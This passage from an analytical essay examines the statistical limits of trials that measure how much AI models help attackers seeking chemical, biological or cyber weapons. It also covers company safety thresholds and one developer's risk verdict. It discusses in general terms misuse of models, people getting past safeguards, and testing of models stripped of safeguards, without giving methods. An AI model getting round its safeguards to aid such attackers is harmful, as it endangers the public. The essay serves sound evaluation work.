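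A trial can also overstate how much AI helps actual attackers. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3% for nineteen people in twenty, and does nothing for the other one, who can't tell good advice from bad. The trial's average would nearly triple, to 2.9%. But people with the right training, or friends who have it, may not need to ask a chatbot about weapons, so those who do ask may be the least able to use the answers. If all the actual attackers were like the one in twenty, their success rate would stay at 1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that testers who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't carried them forward.

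The effect of AI also depends on how long a person persists. If AI doubles a person's weekly chance of success from 1% to 2%, success rates in an eight-week trial would be about 8% without AI and 15% with it. Someone who kept trying for two years would have a 65% chance without AI and an 88% chance with it. The ratio between the two rates shrinks over time because persistent people often succeed without AI, but the gap grows from 7 percentage points to 23.

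AI may also affect how many people try. If 100 people a year attempt a task with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one. If AI makes the task look easier and 300 people attempt it with a 1.45% chance, the expected number rises to more than four. A randomized trial can't measure this increase because the researchers give every participant the task.

### Sixteen researchers on the limits of their trials

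For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They found candidates through a literature search and interviewees' suggestions, and contacted 53 people in all. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Two researchers independently coded each transcript for themes. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the studies dealt with worst-case misuse, and the interviewees did not expect to publish three of the 16.

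Fourteen of the interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, and only one worked at an AI company. Interviews like these can show which problems experienced researchers run into, but not how often those problems occur or how much they have distorted published results.

The interviewees described having to use stand-ins for attackers as a central constraint. Students, professionals and subject experts have different motives and incentives from attackers, and researchers can't always recruit the stand-ins they want. One researcher wanted practicing lawyers for a study of legal work but could afford only law students. Paying participants for success would bring their motivation closer to an attacker's, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

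*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a different kind of stand-in, which OpenAI used to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of the model without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts to simulate an adversary who lacks specialized knowledge and is looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. The exercise could overstate the danger, because an expert can recognize a promising idea that a novice would overlook, or understate it, because a real adversary might keep asking for months.

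Interviewees also pointed out that people differ in their skill with AI. One said that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Another complained that people fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI today from how well they would perform a few years after a model's release. Suggested remedies included measuring AI skill at recruitment, randomizing separately within each skill level, and training everyone beforehand, which Active Site did in its laboratory trial.

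The model may change during a study. A cybersecurity researcher saw a model begin to refuse more requests after an update, and could no longer access the earlier version. If everyone in the AI group gets the update at once, comparing them with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of two models. If people get it at different times, some are testing a different tool from others. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study.

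Comparison conditions also change because developers keep adding AI to ordinary software. One interviewee warned that the danger could grow too gradually for people to notice. For example, if each of ten successive models raised the success rate by a fifth over the previous one, which was by then freely available, the rate would rise about sixfold in total, but most trials would be too small to detect any single increase. Interviewees proposed that researchers state exactly which tools or ways of working AI is replacing, and agree on standard comparison conditions for common settings.

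The choice of tasks raises a similar problem, because a study can cover only a few of the routes an attacker might take. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. If AI helps with only one route in four, a trial of any of the others will find no uplift, but a competent attacker will look for the one that works. Another interviewee doubted whether practice networks resemble real ones: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" A shared library of tasks would spread the work of covering more routes, though Paskov and colleagues note that researchers might then settle on whatever is easiest to measure.

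To limit contamination, the interviewees suggested blocking AI sites, lending out restricted laptops and offering an amnesty to participants who admit to cheating. Some would then remove the cheaters from the data. This would bring self-selection back, because the volunteers most determined to succeed may be the ones who break the rules, and they may resemble attackers more closely than the other participants do.

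The interviewees also suggested using AI agents to test a study's design cheaply, and studying releases in which technical limits determine who gets a tool first. Studying a phased release could work well for office software, but it would reveal little about attacks, because they are rare and attackers hide them. Since every design has weaknesses, Paskov and colleagues advise policymakers to rely on several kinds of studies.

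### Carrying a result over to other people

Researchers can try to reweight a trial's result to fit attackers. Suppose 90% of volunteers have no laboratory training and AI raises their success rate by 1 percentage point, while the other 10% are trained and AI raises theirs by 8 points. The average gain is 1.7 points. If half of would-be attackers have laboratory training, the reweighted gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 points.

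The calculation assumes that a trained attacker gains as much from AI as a trained volunteer does. No trial of volunteers can check this assumption, which would be false if motive or persistence affects the gain. Evaluators would also have to guess, from a handful of known cases, what share of attackers are trained. The estimate would be imprecise too, because a trial with 150 volunteers would include only about 15 trained people, split between two groups.

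Testing skilled people avoids having to guess the mix of users. If people who know both the subject and the AI tools can't complete the task, less skilled people probably can't either. This assumes that no attacker is more skilled or much more patient than the testers. The test also measures how well people can perform with AI, not uplift, which is how much AI improves their performance. Experts might succeed 60% of the time without AI and 70% with it, while novices go from 5% to 25%. AI would then add 20 percentage points for novices and 10 for experts, even though experts still perform far better.

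A third approach is to report the upper tail (the best performers' results) as well as the average. An attack needs only one capable person, so a model that turns a few good participants into excellent ones may matter more than one that helps everybody slightly. But the best performers with AI and the best performers without it are different people, so the gap between their results equals AI's effect on top performers only if the same people would be at the top in both conditions. In a small trial, the top score may also depend on who happened to enroll. In Yu and colleagues' cybersecurity trial, for example, the top scorer worked without AI.

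Evaluators can also plan for the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate. For Active Site's laboratory trial, that means assuming that AI multiplies novices' success rate on a typical task by 2.62 rather than 1.42. This protects against bad luck in a small sample, but it assumes that attackers resemble the volunteers. In the example at the start of this section, a very large trial might give a confidence interval of 1.4 to 1.5, and its upper end would still be far below the tenfold increase for the people who would try.

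If evaluators are willing to assume that AI makes nobody less likely to succeed, they can calculate how large the effect on a small group could be:

largest possible effect on a group = average effect / group's share of the volunteers

In the example, this gives 0.45 / 0.05 = 9 percentage points, which is the true effect on the one in twenty. To rule out a rise of 5 points in a group that size, researchers would have to show that the average rise is below 0.25 points. With a success rate of 1%, that would take about 12,000 people in each arm of the trial, even if the trial found no difference. If nobody in the trial resembles the attackers, the formula gives no limit.

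Companies have sometimes acted without waiting for such evidence. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. In its documentation for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI classed the product as "High capability" in biology and chemistry while admitting that it lacked "definitive evidence" of meaningful help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a newer model. If companies add safeguards whenever they can't rule out a risk, a small or badly designed trial leads to more safeguards, because it rules out very little. The same trial would lead to fewer safeguards if companies waited for proof of uplift.

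### What incident reports leave out

Records of real misuse describe actual attackers, but they cover only the misuse that somebody detected. If a company bans 50 accounts for seeking help with weapons one year and 100 the next, misuse may have doubled, or 1,000 accounts may have tried each year and the company may have caught 5% of them the first year and 10% the second.

The people who get caught are also a biased sample of attackers. Suppose 20 skilled and 80 clumsy people misuse a model, and the company detects and bans 10% of the skilled ones and half of the clumsy ones, which is 2 skilled users and 40 clumsy ones. About 5% of the banned users are skilled, compared with 20% of everyone who misused the model. An evaluator who used the list of bans to reweight a trial would give skilled attackers, the most dangerous group, about a quarter of the weight they should have.

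Uplift is the difference between success rates with and without AI, and incident records provide neither rate. People who fail in private leave no incident to report, so the number of attempts is unknown. Banning a user may stop an attempt halfway, and then nobody learns whether it would have worked. Even if investigators prove that an attacker used AI at every step, they can't observe whether the same person's attack would have failed, taken longer or gone just as well with a search engine.

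Incident records can prove that a kind of misuse occurs and show what people ask for. Researchers can use them to design more realistic tasks, provided they remember that the records overrepresent people careless enough to get caught.

### How companies define their thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons. The next, CB-2, covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits the development of new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for new weapons, so Anthropic may have judged older models against a slightly different standard.

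The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its High threshold for biology at meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline keeps gradual improvements in tools from going unnoticed, but a control group in 2026 can't easily work with the internet of 2021. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to uplift for actors with low to medium resources that would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, so a trial could supply only part of that estimate.

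None of these definitions specifies whether "help" means help on average or help for the people most likely to try. In the opening example, AI barely changes the average but makes one person in twenty ten times as likely to succeed, so a company could reasonably argue either that the model crosses a threshold like CB-1 or that it doesn't.

Some thresholds don't concern uplift. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". Evaluators can test that without recruiting anyone, so volunteers' choices can't bias the result.

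### One verdict and its evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, a threshold that concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists. A direct test would compare teams that have the model with teams that have such a specialist.

Anthropic relied partly on experts who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two of the three chemists rated it as about equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, and none of the experts gave it a 4.

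Anthropic describes no control group for these ratings, so each expert had to judge what they could have done without the model, as respondents in a productivity survey do. The chemists' disagreement also shows how much the result depends on who is on the panel. Even if nine experts drawn at random from a larger pool all gave scores below 4, up to 28% of the pool might give a 4, at 95% confidence.

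A planning exercise came closer to a direct test. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of them on every measure. This suggests that the model can make up for much of a generalist's lack of expertise, which counts somewhat against Anthropic's verdict. But there were only five teams, and the specialists were not described as world leaders. Seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model, but no team tried it without the model.

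The verdict is based mainly on weaknesses that testers kept encountering. The model made overoptimistic plans, rarely produced new ideas, and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Most testers used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses may have been worse in that version, so the released model may be somewhat more capable than the tests suggest.

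*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, also considers it unlikely that the model crosses CB-2. It criticizes Anthropic for relying on subjective scores from what may have been fewer than ten experts, and for not asking an independent group to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities. These criticisms are fair. The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's testers could not get the model to replace a top specialist. It gives weaker support to the claim that no well-resourced team could, because such a team could choose its own members and work for months. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain of its judgment, and it applied expanded biology safeguards anyway, so a mistake would matter less than if it had left them off because of that judgment.

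### Which study does each claim need?

Tests of a model by itself often give the most striking numbers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with about 22% for human experts. The model's score excludes questions it refused to answer, and SecureBio cautions that the score does not describe the help available to users under normal safeguards. The score also doesn't show how much a person would gain from using the model. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, people did far worse than the chatbots they were using. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes a stronger claim, that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Showing this would require comparing Fable 5 with everything else the person could find.

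| Claim | Study it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task by itself | Repeated tests of the model without safeguards | How much it would help a person |
| The model helps novices on average | Randomized trial against internet search, counting everyone assigned | The effect on people unlike the volunteers |
| The model helps some kinds of people much more | Larger trial that randomizes within each skill level | The effect of traits that volunteers lack, such as intent |
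| The model gives no group a large uplift | Trials of several routes with skilled AI users, judged by the upper limit for each group | Untested routes and more determined users |
| The model can replace a top specialist | Blind comparison of teams that have the model with teams that have the specialist | Whether longer projects would turn out the same way |
| A new model adds to the risk from existing ones | Trial that randomly assigns the new or the old model | Total uplift compared with no AI |
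| Safeguards prevent uplift | Trial that randomly assigns versions with safeguards, versions without them, or no AI | Whether attackers would try harder to get round them |
| People are misusing the model | Confirmed incident reports | How many others try, and what they could do without AI |
| AI leads more people to attempt attacks | Counts of attempts before and after access, with a comparison group and constant detection | Attempts that nobody detects |

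The row on safeguards does not show another form of self-selection, which is that people who get past safeguards are probably more skilled than those who don't. Suppose 100 people seek help from a model that would raise the success rate of 10 skilled users by 9 percentage points and do nothing for the other 90, who are unskilled. If safeguards stop 81 of the unskilled users but only 2 of the skilled ones, the company could truthfully report that it stopped 83% of the people who tried, although it prevented only 20% of the uplift.
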